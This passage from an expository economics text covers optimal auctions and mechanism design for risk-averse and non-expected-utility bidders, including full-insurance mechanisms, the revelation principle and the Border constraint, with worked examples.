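In a second-price auction she can bid 0.25, her value for the ticket, and buy only if the price is 0.1. That gives her a quarter chance of gaining 0.9, a quarter chance of losing 0.1 and otherwise nothing, which she values at 0.0125. If she bids above 0.3, she always gets the ticket, and her payoff is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.7, −0.1 or −0.3. She values this at 0.025, so she bids above 0.3. In an English auction she would like to do the same, but if her rival is still there after 0.1, she knows that the ticket will cost her 0.3. Buying it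 is then worth −0.05 to her, so she drops out. She therefore gets the ticket only half the time in the English auction, although she always gets it in the second-price auction.

A bid of 0.25 would be best against a rival known to bid 0.1, and also against one known to bid 0.3, but not when the buyer doesn't know which of the two she faces. In *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, Phade and Anantharam (2021) call a strategy dominant if it is best against everything the others might do, and belief-dominant if it is best under every belief about what they will do. Under expected utility, the two conditions are equivalent.

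Karni and Safra (1989) and William Neilson (1994) studied second-price auctions without assuming that bidders maximise expected utility. According to Phade and Anantharam, Karni and Safra found that the revelation principle holds in general for this auction if and only if bidders maximise expected utility. Chew and Nishimura's *Revenue non-equivalence between the English and the second-price auctions* (2003) reports experimental evidence that English and second-price auctions earn different revenue. Nakajima credits Chew and Nishimura with showing that the equivalence fails when bidders have Allais-type preferences and the object is risky. In Lucking-Reiley's field experiment with trading cards, the two auctions earned roughly the same revenue, as one would expect if buyers know what the cards are worth to them.

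### When direct mechanisms are enough

In a sealed-bid auction, the revelation principle does not depend on expected utility. An honest report gives the bidder the lottery she would have chosen through her own bid, while a false report gives her the lottery from a bid she could have made but did not. She therefore has no reason to misreport, however she values lotteries, provided that she picks a single bid and does not randomise. The argument also covers open auctions if bidders commit to a complete plan at the start.

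Without commitment, the comparison changes. In the direct mechanism built from the Dutch auction with φ(p) = p/2 + p²/2, each bidder reports a value, and the bidder with the higher report wins and pays 0.6 times that report. A bidder with a value of 0.8 should now report 0.787, because she decides before learning anything about her rival. In an earlier version of his paper, Nakajima (2010) stated that no simultaneous-move game replicates the Dutch equilibrium. Partly for this reason, he considered the optimal auction for Allais-type bidders a very difficult open question.

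The failure need not reduce the seller's revenue. In this example, a static full-insurance mechanism that gives the object to the bidder with the higher value and leaves bidders as little as incentive compatibility allows would earn 0.417, more than the Dutch auction's 0.400. The order reverses if φ(p) = 0.9p + 0.1p¹⁰¹, which is nearly linear except close to 1, where its slope reaches 11. Sophisticated bidders in a Dutch auction then bid 11/12 of their values, and the seller earns 0.611. No static auction can earn more than about 0.434, because the lower bound on the slope of V guarantees each bidder at least 90% of what a risk-neutral bidder would get from the same allocation.

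The revelation principle can also fail for static mechanisms if bidders randomise. In one of Phade and Anantharam's examples, a participant can choose between three options. The first pays about 4.6 or nothing with equal probability, the second about 3.3 or 1 with equal probability, and the third 1.99 for certain. With her prospect-theory weights, the first two are worth 2 each, so she may toss a coin to choose between them. Once the coin has landed, she has an option worth 2. A direct mechanism would have to toss the coin for her after she reports, so she would face a single lottery over four sums, worth only 1.985 to her. She would rather misreport and take 1.99. This cannot happen under expected utility, where a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either.

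The same happens with φ(p) = p². A half chance of 1 is worth the same as a certain 1/4, but a coin toss between the two is worth only 3/16.

Phade and Anantharam restore the principle by having the organiser send each participant a randomly drawn private message before collecting reports. The organiser then chooses the outcome using both the messages and the reports. The messages replace the participants' own randomisation. Anything that an equilibrium can achieve under such a scheme is also achievable with truthful reports, and participants report truthfully regardless of the message they receive. For ordinary (Bayes–Nash) equilibrium the messages must be private, because public messages would reveal the results of the others' randomisation to each participant. With dominant strategies public messages are enough, and it is an open question whether the result also holds for private ones.

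### Selling to bidders who cannot commit

*A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity* (Bose and Daripa, 2009) shows how much a seller can gain from buyers who re-evaluate. Its two buyers are risk-neutral but unsure how the other's value is distributed. Each puts weight 1 − ε on a distribution F and weight ε on whichever distribution is worst for her, so she values a probability p of gaining 1 at (1 − ε)p if she might lose, but at 1 if she is certain to win. After each refusal, she updates her beliefs and applies the weight ε again to what may happen next.

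The seller announces a falling list of prices. At each price he offers the object to the buyers privately, in random order. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a buyer would gain 0.05 by accepting now. If she waits for the next price, she gives weight 0.1 to losing the object, so by her own reckoning she loses at least a tenth of that gain, or 0.005. If the next price is only 0.0025 lower, she does better to accept now. This remains true however small ε is, provided the price steps are smaller still. In equilibrium the seller can therefore sell to all but the lowest values, and leave those who buy with as little surplus as he likes. The best static mechanism for the same buyers leaves them a surplus that approaches the risk-neutral amount as ε shrinks.

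These buyers' weighting function φ jumps at 1, so its slope there is infinite. As φ′(1) grows, the Dutch bid θφ′(1)/(1 + φ′(1)) approaches θ, which is Bose and Daripa's result.

Perhaps surprisingly, it relies on sophistication. A sophisticated buyer knows that if she refuses this price she will accept the next one, so she compares only those two. Suppose her value is 0.8, ε is 0.1, and her rival's value is uniform and he pays nearly all of it. With price steps of at most 0.0025, the sophisticated buyer buys at 0.75 or above. A naive buyer plans to wait until the price is 0.4, and at 0.75 she much prefers that plan to buying. She keeps waiting until the price is about 0.53, when the weight she puts on losing outweighs the discount. A committed buyer waits for 0.4, as a risk-neutral one would.

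Bose and Daripa accept that extracting almost all the surplus depends on their model of ambiguity, in which a buyer puts a fixed weight on losing however short the wait. But the seller needs only a lower bound on ε and need not know F exactly. Bose and Daripa regard the failure of the revelation principle as the more general lesson.

Bose and Mutuswami (2012), in *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, use the same device for a different purpose. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, no voluntary scheme without outside money can guarantee trade whenever it is worthwhile. If the buyer is even slightly unsure how the seller's cost is distributed, a falling sequence of prices achieves almost all worthwhile trades, because the buyer accepts almost as soon as the price drops below her value. The scheme has to be sequential,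 because with a static direct mechanism a small amount of ambiguity can improve the outcome only slightly.

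## Why the seller gains by insuring bidders

In a sealed-bid auction the seller cannot profit from bidders who change their minds, but he can still sell them insurance. The first-price auction is the best for the seller among auctions that pay losers nothing, but he can do better if he is allowed to pay losers.

In the running example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.533 in the first-price auction. She gains 0.267 if she wins and nothing if she loses. As before, the seller gains by making her better off when she loses and charging her more when she wins. Now that he may pay losers, he can continue until she is equally well off either way. She then pays 0.629 if she wins and receives 0.171 if she loses. Her payoff is still 0.171, but her expected payment rises from 0.427 to 0.469.

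The seller would lose money if he insured the bidder any further. Losing the auction would become the better outcome for her, so the decision weight on winning would jump from 0.64 to 0.96. She would then pay only 0.04 cents more when she wins in return for another cent when she loses.

This calculation keeps truthful bidders as well off as before, but it leaves out what a bidder could get by misreporting her value. Insurance changes that payoff too, and might tempt her to lie.

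### The full-insurance theorem

Gershkov and colleagues prove that insurance creates no such temptation for bidders with constant risk aversion and a taste for diversification. For any incentive compatible mechanism, there is a full-insurance mechanism that has the same allocation, gives every bidder the same payoff and earns the seller at least as much. To construct it, the seller keeps the rule for who wins, works out the payoff V(θ) in the original mechanism, and replaces all the payments:

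- a winner who reported θ pays θ − V(θ);
- a loser who reported θ receives V(θ).

A truthful bidder ends up with V(θ) in both cases. The proof needs three properties of U, the certain sum that a bidder finds as good as a lottery:

- Cash invariance: U(x + b) = U(x) + b for any certain sum b.
- Super-additivity: U(x + y) ≥ U(x) + U(y).
- Weak risk aversion: U(x) is never above the mean of x.

Dual utility with a convex φ has all three.

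To check incentives, let X be what a truthful bidder with value s gains in the original mechanism, which may be random. Let W equal 1 if the report s wins and 0 if it loses. A bidder with value θ who reports s gets X, plus an extra θ − s if she wins. Since the original mechanism is incentive compatible,

V(θ) ≥ U(X + (θ − s)W) ≥ U(X) + U((θ − s)W) = V(s) + U((θ − s)W).

The second inequality follows from super-additivity. In the new mechanism, the same lie gives her V(s) for certain plus (θ − s)W. By cash invariance, the value of this payoff equals the right-hand side, which is no more than V(θ), so she has no reason to lie.

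To compare revenue, let D be a truthful bidder's new payment minus her old one in each state. Her old gain was V(θ) + D, which she valued at V(θ), so U(D) = 0 by cash invariance. Weak risk aversion then implies that the mean of D is at least zero, so she pays at least as much on average as before. The average increase is exactly the risk premium that the original mechanism wasted.

With φ(p) = p² and no reserve, the first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions have the same allocation and payoffs, so insuring any of them produces the same mechanism. Its revenue is 1/2, which is the surplus of 2/3 minus the bidders' payoffs of 1/6. The seller gains 1/18 compared with the first-price auction and 1/6 compared with each of the others.

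### Why lying becomes less attractive

Gershkov and colleagues note in their 2020 draft that, for given payoffs from truthful reports, the incentive to misreport is smallest under full insurance. The table shows what a bidder with a value of 0.8 and φ(p) = p² gets from various reports if her rival is truthful. In the first-price auction, "reporting" a value means making the equilibrium bid for that value.

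| Report | First-price | Second-price | Insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 0.7 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.8 (truthful) | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.144 |
| 1.0 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

Insurance makes no difference to a bidder who under-reports. Under-reporting brings her extra money when she wins, and winning is already the better outcome in the two standard auctions. The extra money is therefore comonotonic with the rest of her payoff, so super-additivity holds with equality.

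A bidder who over-reports loses money when she wins. In a standard auction this loss falls in states where she is relatively well off, so it narrows the gap between winning and losing and partly hedges her risk. An insured bidder has no gap to narrow, and the same loss exposes her to a new risk. A report of 0.9 costs her 0.027 under full insurance but only about 0.009 in the first-price auction. (A report of 1.0 always wins, so the risk of losing disappears in all three mechanisms.)

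### Bounds on revenue

The theorem holds payoffs fixed, but the seller would also like to reduce them. Under full insurance there are no risk premia, so revenue from one bidder is the average of θQ(θ) − V(θ). The slope V′(θ) can lie anywhere between g(Q(θ)) and 1 − g(1 − Q(θ)), where g is the binary-lottery weight. Integrating by parts, as in Myerson's derivation, turns these limits on the slope into limits on revenue. The most the seller can earn from one bidder is

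∫₀¹ [θQ(θ) − ((1 − F(θ))/f(θ)) · g(Q(θ))] f(θ) dθ − V(0),

and the least he can earn under full insurance is

∫₀¹ [θQ(θ) − ((1 − F(θ))/f(θ)) · (1 − g(1 − Q(θ)))] f(θ) dθ − V(0).

For risk-neutral bidders g(Q) = Q, and both expressions reduce to Myerson's formula.

The upper bound also applies to mechanisms without insurance, because insuring the bidders never lowers revenue. The lower bound does not apply to these mechanisms. In an earlier example, bidders were better off by 0.1 when they lost than when they won, and they received the highest payoffs that incentive compatibility allows. That mechanism earns 0.133, while a full-insurance mechanism with the same payoffs earns 1/6. The difference of 1/30 is the bidders' risk premia.

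The next table gives the range of revenue under full insurance for two bidders with uniform values, when the bidder with the higher value always wins and a bidder with a value of 0 gets nothing.

| Bidders' preferences | Lowest revenue | Highest revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gul's disappointment aversion, β = 1 | 0.212 | 0.439 |
| Dual utility, φ(p) = p² | 0.167 | 0.500 |

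The seller can earn any revenue within the range by choosing a slope between the two extremes, so revenue equivalence fails badly under full insurance. With φ(p) = p², one mechanism can earn three times as much as another even though both award the object in the same way, give a bidder with the lowest value a payoff of zero and expose no truthful bidder to risk.

The bounds depend on preferences only through g, so to reach the upper bound a seller needs to know how bidders value a chance of a single prize, but not how they value more complicated lotteries. Mean-dispersion preferences with r = 1 have the same g as φ(p) = p², so they allow the same maximum of 1/2. Insuring the second-price auction raises revenue from 0.333 to only 0.467, because these bidders get higher payoffs from that auction than dual-utility bidders do, and the insurance in the theorem leaves those payoffs unchanged. The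 seller earns the remaining 0.033 by lowering payoffs to the bound.

### The Santa Claus auction

Riley and Samuelson's "Santa Claus" auction was an early full-insurance mechanism. With two bidders and a reserve of r, the seller's gift to everyone who bids b ≥ r is

S(b) = ∫ᵣᵇ F(x) dx,

which makes it an equilibrium for everyone to bid her value, as Riley and Samuelson show. A small increase in the bid then adds F(b) to the gift for each unit of the increase, which exactly covers the extra amount that a risk-neutral bidder expects to pay.

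With uniform values and no reserve, the gift is b²/2 and revenue is 1/3. For bidders with φ(p) = p², the slope of V is then θ, halfway between its two bounds, so this revenue is the midpoint of the range from 1/6 to 1/2. The seller can reach either end of that range by changing only the gift.

| Gift for a bid of b | Gift at b = 0.8 | Net payment by a winner who bids 0.8 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
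| b³/3 | 0.171 | 0.629 | 1/2 |
| b²/2 | 0.320 | 0.480 | 1/3 |
| b² − b³/3 | 0.469 | 0.331 | 1/6 |

Each of the three gifts gives V a slope within the bounds, so it is optimal for a bidder with φ(p) = p² to bid her value.

A seller who offers the smallest gift has to know how risk averse his bidders are. A risk-neutral bidder with a value of 0.8 who took part against a truthful rival would bid about 0.55. Riley and Samuelson's gift is safer because it makes truthful bidding optimal for both risk-neutral and risk-averse bidders.

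With the original gift, Myerson's reserve of 1/2 raises revenue. But when the seller makes the gifts as small as possible for bidders with φ(p) = p², the same reserve lowers revenue from 0.500 to 0.469. Without a reserve, a bidder with value θ contributes θ² − (1 − θ)θ² = θ³ to revenue at the upper bound. This is never negative, so excluding bidders can only reduce revenue.

### Insurance under expected utility

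Revenue equivalence also fails for risk-averse bidders who maximise expected utility, but fully insuring them is usually a poor choice for the seller. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, explain that the seller can charge bidders for removing risk but can also use risk to discourage eager bidders from bidding low, and these two aims conflict.

The seller can charge eager bidders more by exposing reluctant bidders to risk, leaving them much better off when they win than when they lose. An eager bidder who imitates a reluctant one gains the difference between their values whenever she wins. With this risk, she receives that gain when extra money matters less to her, so imitation is less attractive.

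Suppose the seller starts from full insurance and then makes winning better than losing by a small amount δ for bidders with low values. If the utility function is smooth, the risk premium is of order δ². The fall in the marginal utility of money between losing and winning is of order δ, and so is the reduction in what the seller must leave to bidders with higher values. For small δ this reduction exceeds the premium, so the seller should impose some risk.

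With dual utility, the risk premium is itself of order δ, and the seller gains nothing from the risk. An imitator's extra gain, however small, makes winning her better outcome, so she gives winning the low weight g(Q) even if truthful bidders are fully insured. The seller can therefore insure truthful bidders and still deter imitators.

Second-order risk aversion also limits how much the seller can earn from full insurance. A small misreport then exposes a bidder to negligible risk, so V′(θ) = Q(θ). Fully insured bidders therefore keep at least as much as risk-neutral bidders would under the same allocation. Gershkov and colleagues conclude that revenue cannot exceed Myerson's formula. The argument requires only that the premium for a small risk is second-order, so it does not depend on expected utility.

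A bidder with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−2x) values an even chance of receiving 1 at 0.28, close to the 0.25 of a bidder with φ(p) = p². The two differ more when, under full insurance, they imitate someone whose value is 0.01 lower and who wins with probability 0.8. Imitation then gives them an extra 0.01 with probability 0.8. The first bidder values this chance at 0.00798, almost its mean of 0.008, while the second values it at only 0.0064. Revenue from two bidders of each kind is as follows.

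| Mechanism, no reserve | u(x) = −e^(−2x) | φ(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| First-price | 0.374 | 0.444 |
| Full insurance, at best | 0.333 | 0.500 |

With a reserve of 1/2, full insurance still earns less than the first-price auction from the expected-utility bidders. Full insurance earns at most 5/12, or 0.417, which is what the second-price auction earns, while the first-price auction earns 0.424. Maskin and Riley prove more generally that, for an object with a known monetary value, a first-price auction earns more than a second-price auction with the same reserve, and a full-insurance auction with that reserve earns the same as the second-price auction.

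They also describe the optimal auction under expected utility, but do not find an explicit formula for it. Under some conditions on preferences and the distribution of values, every bidder with a chance of winning is better off winning than losing, except one with the highest possible value. That bidder gets full insurance, because there is no bidder with a higher value who might want to imitate her. Losers with low values pay something, while losers with high values receive money. In the full-insurance mechanisms for dual utility, by contrast, no loser pays anything.

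Matthews had studied the same problem in 1983 for bidders with constant absolute risk aversion, like the one with u(x) = −e^(−2x). Gershkov and colleagues describe his optimal auction as a modified first-price auction, in which the seller charges low bidders an entry fee and sells high bidders partial insurance.

Such bidders are indifferent between first-price and second-price auctions, but not every expected-utility maximiser is. *Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers* (Matthews, 1987) shows that bidders prefer the second-price auction if their absolute risk aversion falls as they become richer.

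Maskin and Riley found one important exception to their case against insurance. Suppose that owning the object adds a fixed amount to a bidder's utility and does not change how much she values money. The seller should then charge her the same amount whether she wins or loses, so that her wealth does not depend on the outcome. If he charged different amounts, a bidder who imitated another would bear the same monetary risk as the bidder she imitated and dislike it just as much. The risk would therefore not discourage imitation, and the seller would lose the money that bidders would pay to avoid it.

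### Lotteries when willingness to pay depends on wealth

An example in *Auction design without quasilinear preferences* (Baisa, 2017) also falls under this exception. A bidder has 100 dollars, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and owning the object adds 4 to her utility. She would pay at most 64 dollars for it, because √36 + 4 = √100. But she would pay proportionally more for a small chance of getting it. If the seller charges 70 dollars for certainty of getting the object and proportionally less for smaller chances, she buys a 33% chance for about 23 dollars, which she owes whether she wins or loses. She buys some chance whenever the price for certainty is below 80 dollars.

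Baisa explains this by treating the object as a normal good, meaning that people will pay more for it when they are richer. A bidder still has all her money when she buys her first percentage point of winning probability. After paying for a large chance of winning, she is poorer and so is willing to pay less for another percentage point.

A seller can take advantage of this by holding a raffle. Suppose ten bidders have these preferences. A standard auction in which only the winner pays can earn at most 64 dollars, since nobody will pay more than that for the object. But each bidder would pay up to 7.84 dollars for a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so a raffle could bring in 78.40 dollars.

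A seller who does not know the bidders' preferences could easily set the wrong price for raffle tickets. Baisa instead proposes a "probability demand mechanism", in which each bidder reports how much winning probability she would buy at every price. The seller then divides a total probability of one among them, using rules similar to Vickrey's for a divisible good. Baisa proves that with enough bidders, this mechanism earns more than any standard auction, even one with reserve prices or entry fees.

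Selling lotteries can help a seller when a payment changes what bidders would pay for the object. This reason does not apply to bidders with constant risk aversion, because a payment does not change what they would pay. A bidder who gives a probability p the weight φ(p) = p² and values the object at 64 dollars would pay only 64 cents for a one-in-ten chance of getting it, so ten such bidders would pay 6.40 dollars in total for the raffle.

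## The optimal mechanism for a single buyer

Bidders with constant risk aversion pay little for a chance of winning an object, but a seller can still profit from allocating it at random if he also insures the buyer against the outcome. This works even with a single buyer.

With one buyer the Border constraint disappears, because the seller can choose any winning probability between 0 and 1 for each value. He loses nothing by fully insuring her, and he leaves a buyer with a value of 0 with nothing. Using the upper bound on revenue under full insurance, he chooses Q to maximise

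∫₀¹ [θQ(θ) − g(Q(θ)) · (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] f(θ) dθ.

Link (c) of Myerson's derivation fails here. For a risk-neutral buyer, g(Q) = Q and revenue is linear in Q. If g is convex, revenue is concave in Q, and a probability between 0 and 1 may earn more than either extreme.

### Why a risk-neutral buyer should face a fixed price

A seller who faces a risk-neutral buyer can do no better than to name a price and refuse to bargain. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, compared this policy with every form of haggling a seller could commit to, including a threat that he might end talks if the buyer refuses an offer. Haggling lets the seller charge eager buyers more, but also encourages them to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one, and he loses more from these refusals than he gains from the higher prices.

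A single take-it-or-leave-it price is optimal because expected revenue is linear in the probabilities of sale. Suppose a mechanism sells to a buyer of value θ with probability Q(θ). The seller could achieve the same allocation by offering a random take-it-or-leave-it price that is at most θ with probability Q(θ). The two schemes earn the same by revenue equivalence. But a random price earns the average of what its possible prices earn, so it earns no more than the best of them. If values are uniform on [0, 1], a price of p earns p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Riley and Zeckhauser left risk-averse buyers as a possible extension.

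### Selling a chance to a risk-averse buyer

Suppose the object is worth either 1 or 1/2 to the buyer, with equal probability. Fixed prices of 1 and 1/2 each earn 1/2 on average. The seller could instead offer the buyer a choice between getting the object for certain at a high price and having a chance x of buying it for 1/2.

A low-value buyer is willing to take the chance, although she gains nothing from it. A high-value buyer who took it would gain 1/2 with probability x. If she is risk-neutral, this is worth x/2 to her, so the seller can charge her 1 − x/2 for certainty. His expected revenue is

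½(1 − x/2) + ½(x/2) = ½,

whatever x is. If she has dual utility with φ(p) = p², the chance is worth only x²/2 to her. The seller can charge her 1 − x²/2, and his revenue rises to 1/2 + (x − x²)/4. The best choice is x = 1/2, which earns 0.5625. A high-value buyer then pays 7/8, while a low-value buyer has an even chance of buying at 1/2.

Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Possibly-Final Offers*, study this scheme as a bargaining tactic against buyers who maximise expected utility. In the example, the seller would ask for 7/8 and, if the buyer refused, would walk away half the time and otherwise lower the price to 1/2. They show that for any degree of risk aversion, the tactic beats every fixed price for some mixtures of high-value and low-value buyers. As buyers become extremely risk averse, the seller earns almost as much as if he knew their values. He often doesn't have to convince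 a buyer of an exact probability, because her suspicion that he might walk away may be enough.

### Which buyers get the object

With a continuous range of values, the seller has to choose a probability for each, and he faces the same trade-off as in Myerson's derivation. The only difference is that a little more winning probability at θ now obliges him to leave buyers with higher values g′(Q) more per unit of probability, instead of 1. At the best Q the gain θf(θ) equals the loss g′(Q)(1 − F(θ)), so

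g′(Q(θ)) = θf(θ)/(1 − F(θ)).

The ratio on the right rises with θ if the hazard rate f/(1 − F) is increasing, and the slope g′ rises with Q if g is convex. Under these two conditions, buyers with higher values get the object with a higher probability. If the ratio is below g′(0), giving the buyer even a small chance of getting the object costs the seller more than it brings in, so he excludes her. If the ratio is above g′(1), he sells to her for certain. Between these limits, he sells to her with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

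For a risk-neutral buyer, g′ is 1 everywhere, so the two limits coincide at Myerson's reserve price. For a risk-averse buyer, g is convex and runs from 0 to 1, so its slope is at most 1 at the start and at least 1 at the end. The seller therefore excludes fewer buyers and serves fewer of them for certain.

If a buyer has Gul's disappointment aversion with β = 1 and a value drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the ratio is θ/(1 − θ) and the slope of g runs from 1/2 to 2. The seller never sells to a buyer whose value is below 1/3 and always sells to one whose value is above 2/3. Between these values, the buyer wins with probability 2 − √(2(1 − θ)/θ), which is 0.586 for a value of 1/2. The seller's expected revenue is 0.260.

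### The running example

With φ(p) = p² and uniform values, the condition becomes 2Q = θ/(1 − θ), so

Q(θ) = θ/(2(1 − θ)) for θ up to 2/3, and Q(θ) = 1 above.

The seller excludes nobody with a positive value, because g′(0) = 0. To find the payments, he first works out the payoff that he has to leave the buyer, V(θ) = ∫₀^θ g(Q(t)) dt. For values up to 2/3 this is

V(θ) = ¼[θ/(1 − θ) + θ + 2 ln(1 − θ)],

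and above 2/3 it rises one for one with her value. As in any full-insurance mechanism, a loser receives V(θ) and a winner pays θ − V(θ). (The general formula in the 2020 draft by Gershkov and colleagues has the winner paying θ + V(θ), which is a sign error. Their worked example is right, and so is the formula in the 2021 version.)

| Value | Chance of getting the object | Payment if she gets it | Compensation if she does not | Expected payment | Payment at a fixed price of 1/2 |
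|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.011 | 0.122 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.533 | 0.067 | 0.383 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.549 | none needed | 0.549 | 0.500 |

Every buyer with a value above 2/3 pays (ln 3)/2, or about 0.549. Expected revenue is (ln 3)/4, or about 0.275, which is 10% more than the fixed price of 1/2 earns. The seller earns less from a buyer with a value of 0.6, who would certainly have paid the fixed price, but makes up for this by selling something to buyers with low values and charging more to those with high values.

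The optimal mechanism earns more than the fixed price only because it insures the buyer. Without insurance, the seller could achieve the same allocation by drawing a price at random between 0 and 2/3. The buyer would accept any price below her value, and her payoff would be the same V(θ), but the seller would earn only 0.216, less than from the fixed price. The remaining 0.059 of the optimal mechanism's revenue is the risk premium he collects by insuring her.

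Buyers with values below about 0.54 are better off than under the fixed price, and the others are worse off. The buyer's average payoff falls from 0.125 to 0.108, although the probability of a sale rises from 0.5 to 0.549.

The seller earns more when the buyer is more risk averse. Under the best mechanism, she earns 0.302 if φ(p) = p³ and 0.389 if φ(p) = p¹⁰. As the exponent grows, revenue approaches 1/2, the average value of the object. A buyer this risk averse gives almost no weight to a gain that she might miss, so a very small chance of not getting the object is enough to deter her from imitating a buyer with a lower value.

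### An unreliable good with a full warranty

Gershkov and colleagues point out that Q can also stand for quality, meaning the probability that a product works. The contract for a buyer with value 0.6 is then a product that works with probability 0.75, sold for 0.533 with a warranty that pays 0.6 if the product fails. In that case the buyer gets her money back plus 0.067. The seller offers this product even though a perfectly reliable one would cost him no more to make.

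Real manufacturers sometimes do something similar. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, observe that firms may intentionally damage some of their output to charge different customers different prices, and that this may leave nobody worse off. In the running example, however, it makes buyers with high values worse off.

The standard account of why a monopolist sells low quality comes from Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*. Their consumers value a product of quality q at θq, and better products cost more to make, at an increasing rate. Suppose the monopolist starts by selling a low-value consumer the quality at which her value for a little more of it equals its cost. If he then lowers her quality slightly, he loses almost nothing on her. But her product becomes less attractive to consumers with higher values, so he can raise the price of theirs, and this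 gain is of a larger order than the loss. He continues until

θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) = marginal cost of quality.

The left-hand side is Myerson's virtual value. Only a consumer with the highest value gets the quality she would buy in a competitive market.

If quality were free, profit in this model would be linear in quality, and the monopolist would sell each consumer either the best product or nothing. He offers intermediate qualities because of the rising cost. For a risk-averse buyer, her own preferences play that part, as one can see by rewriting revenue at a value θ as

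ψ(θ)Q + [Q − g(Q)] · (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

The first term is what the seller would earn from a risk-neutral buyer. The second is what he saves because buyers with higher values dislike the risk of imitating this one. This second term is zero when Q is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it favours unreliable products.

McAfee shows in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that selling a damaged version of a product is unprofitable if it is worth the same proportion of the full product's value to every customer. A product that works with probability Q and has no warranty is such a version. A buyer with φ(p) = p² values it at Q²θ, whatever her θ, so a seller who charged for it in advance could not beat the fixed price of 1/2. The warranty matters because it makes the proportion differ between buyers. The contract designed for a value of 0.6 is worth 0.6 to that buyer before she pays for it, as much as a perfect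 product. To a buyer with a value of 0.8, it is worth 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.7125, or 89% of a perfect product. The seller can therefore charge the first buyer almost her full value without attracting the second.

*Monopoly Provision of Quality and Warranties* (Moore and Matthews, 1987) studies a monopolist who chooses quality, warranty and price together. According to Gershkov and colleagues, his customers are risk-averse expected-utility maximisers, and costs are such that he never offers a perfectly reliable product. More eager buyers pay higher prices and bring him more profit, but they may get lower quality or less warranty coverage. Quality always rises with eagerness if buyers have constant absolute risk aversion, and coverage always does if their risk tolerance is a concave function of wealth. The usual method of checking only whether buyers want to imitate the buyers closest to them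 in eagerness does not work in this model, so Moore and Matthews developed new techniques for comparing buyers who are further apart.

Constant risk aversion makes the problem much simpler because the seller always provides full coverage and only has to choose quality. Under the conditions above, quality rises with the buyer's value.

A seller who uses a lottery instead of an unreliable product must run it honestly, as promised. The seller is better off by θ if the buyer wins than if she loses, while she is indifferent because she is insured. Once she has reported her value, both would be happy to skip the draw and let her win. But if buyers expected this, they would all claim low values. Miller and colleagues note the common criticism that nobody can tell from a single outcome whether a seller used the promised probabilities. They reply that in their scheme no money changes hands without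 a sale, so there is nothing to enforce. A seller who owes the loser compensation cannot use this defence. But if the product really is unreliable, its failure takes the place of the draw.

### When g is not convex

Suppose the buyer uses the more pessimistic of two weighting functions at each p. The first is p². The second rises in a straight line from 0 to 5/16 at p = 3/4, then in a steeper line to 1 at p = 1. Her g follows p² up to p = 5/12, where it switches to the second function and its slope suddenly drops.

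Gershkov and colleagues solve such cases by replacing g with its convex envelope ḡ, the highest convex function that is nowhere above g. In the example, ḡ follows p² up to p = 1/4, then runs in a straight line below g to the corner at p = 3/4, and follows g from there.

Replacing g with ḡ does not change the most the seller can earn at each value. Since ḡ is never above g, revenue calculated with ḡ is at least as high as with g. Wherever ḡ is below g, it is a straight line, so revenue calculated with ḡ is linear in p there. One end of the line therefore gives at least as much revenue as any point between the ends. Because ḡ equals g at the ends, the seller can earn the same amount with the true g.

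With uniform values, the winning probability in the example rises to 1/4 at a value of 1/3, and then jumps to 3/4. It stays there until the value reaches 11/15 (about 0.73), and then jumps to 1.

Jing and Radner (2004), in *Nonconvex Production Technology and Price Discrimination*, found the same kind of gaps in the range of qualities sold in Mussa and Rosen's model when the cost of quality is not convex. Costs can take this form when a firm uses several technologies, as printer makers do with ink-jet and laser printing. The firm sets its prices as if its costs followed their convex envelope. It sells no quality at which the true cost is above the envelope, and none inside a stretch where the cost is a straight line.

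The seller also has to check that the resulting Q does not decrease, since he chose it separately for each value. Gershkov and colleagues show that it does not if

θ − ḡ′(1) · (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

is increasing and ḡ′(1) is finite. A little more winning probability at value θ adds θ − ḡ′(p)(1 − F(θ))/f(θ) to revenue. The slope ḡ′(p) is never larger than ḡ′(1), so if the expression is increasing with the largest slope, it is increasing with every smaller one. Extra probability is then worth more to the seller at higher values, and he has no reason to give less of it to buyers who value the object more. An increasing hazard rate is enough to guarantee this.

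When the corresponding condition fails in Mussa and Rosen's model, the monopolist has to sell the same quality to a range of consumers. A seller facing a buyer with first-order risk aversion may have more freedom, because a winning probability that falls as the buyer's value rises can still be incentive compatible.

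## The optimal auction with several bidders

In the running example, a seller with one buyer should give her the object for certain if her value is above 2/3. He cannot promise this to two bidders, because with probability 1/9 both have values above 2/3. The winning probabilities he chooses for different values must therefore be compatible with having a single object.

### The Border constraint

Suppose n bidders draw their values from the same distribution, with density f, and a bidder with value θ wins with probability Q(θ). For any set of values A, the winner's value lies in A with probability n∫_A Q(θ)f(θ)dθ. This cannot exceed the probability that at least one bidder has a value in A. Kim Border proved in 1991 that if this inequality holds for every set A, some rule for awarding one object gives the bidders exactly the winning probabilities Q.

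If Q is non-decreasing, it is enough to check the sets that contain all values above some θ. The Border constraint is then

∫_θ^1 Q(t)f(t) dt ≤ ∫_θ^1 F(t)ⁿ⁻¹f(t) dt for every θ.

If the object always goes to the bidder with the highest value, a bidder with value t wins with probability F(t)ⁿ⁻¹. Every inequality holds with equality under this efficient allocation, so no other allocation lets bidders above any given value win more often.

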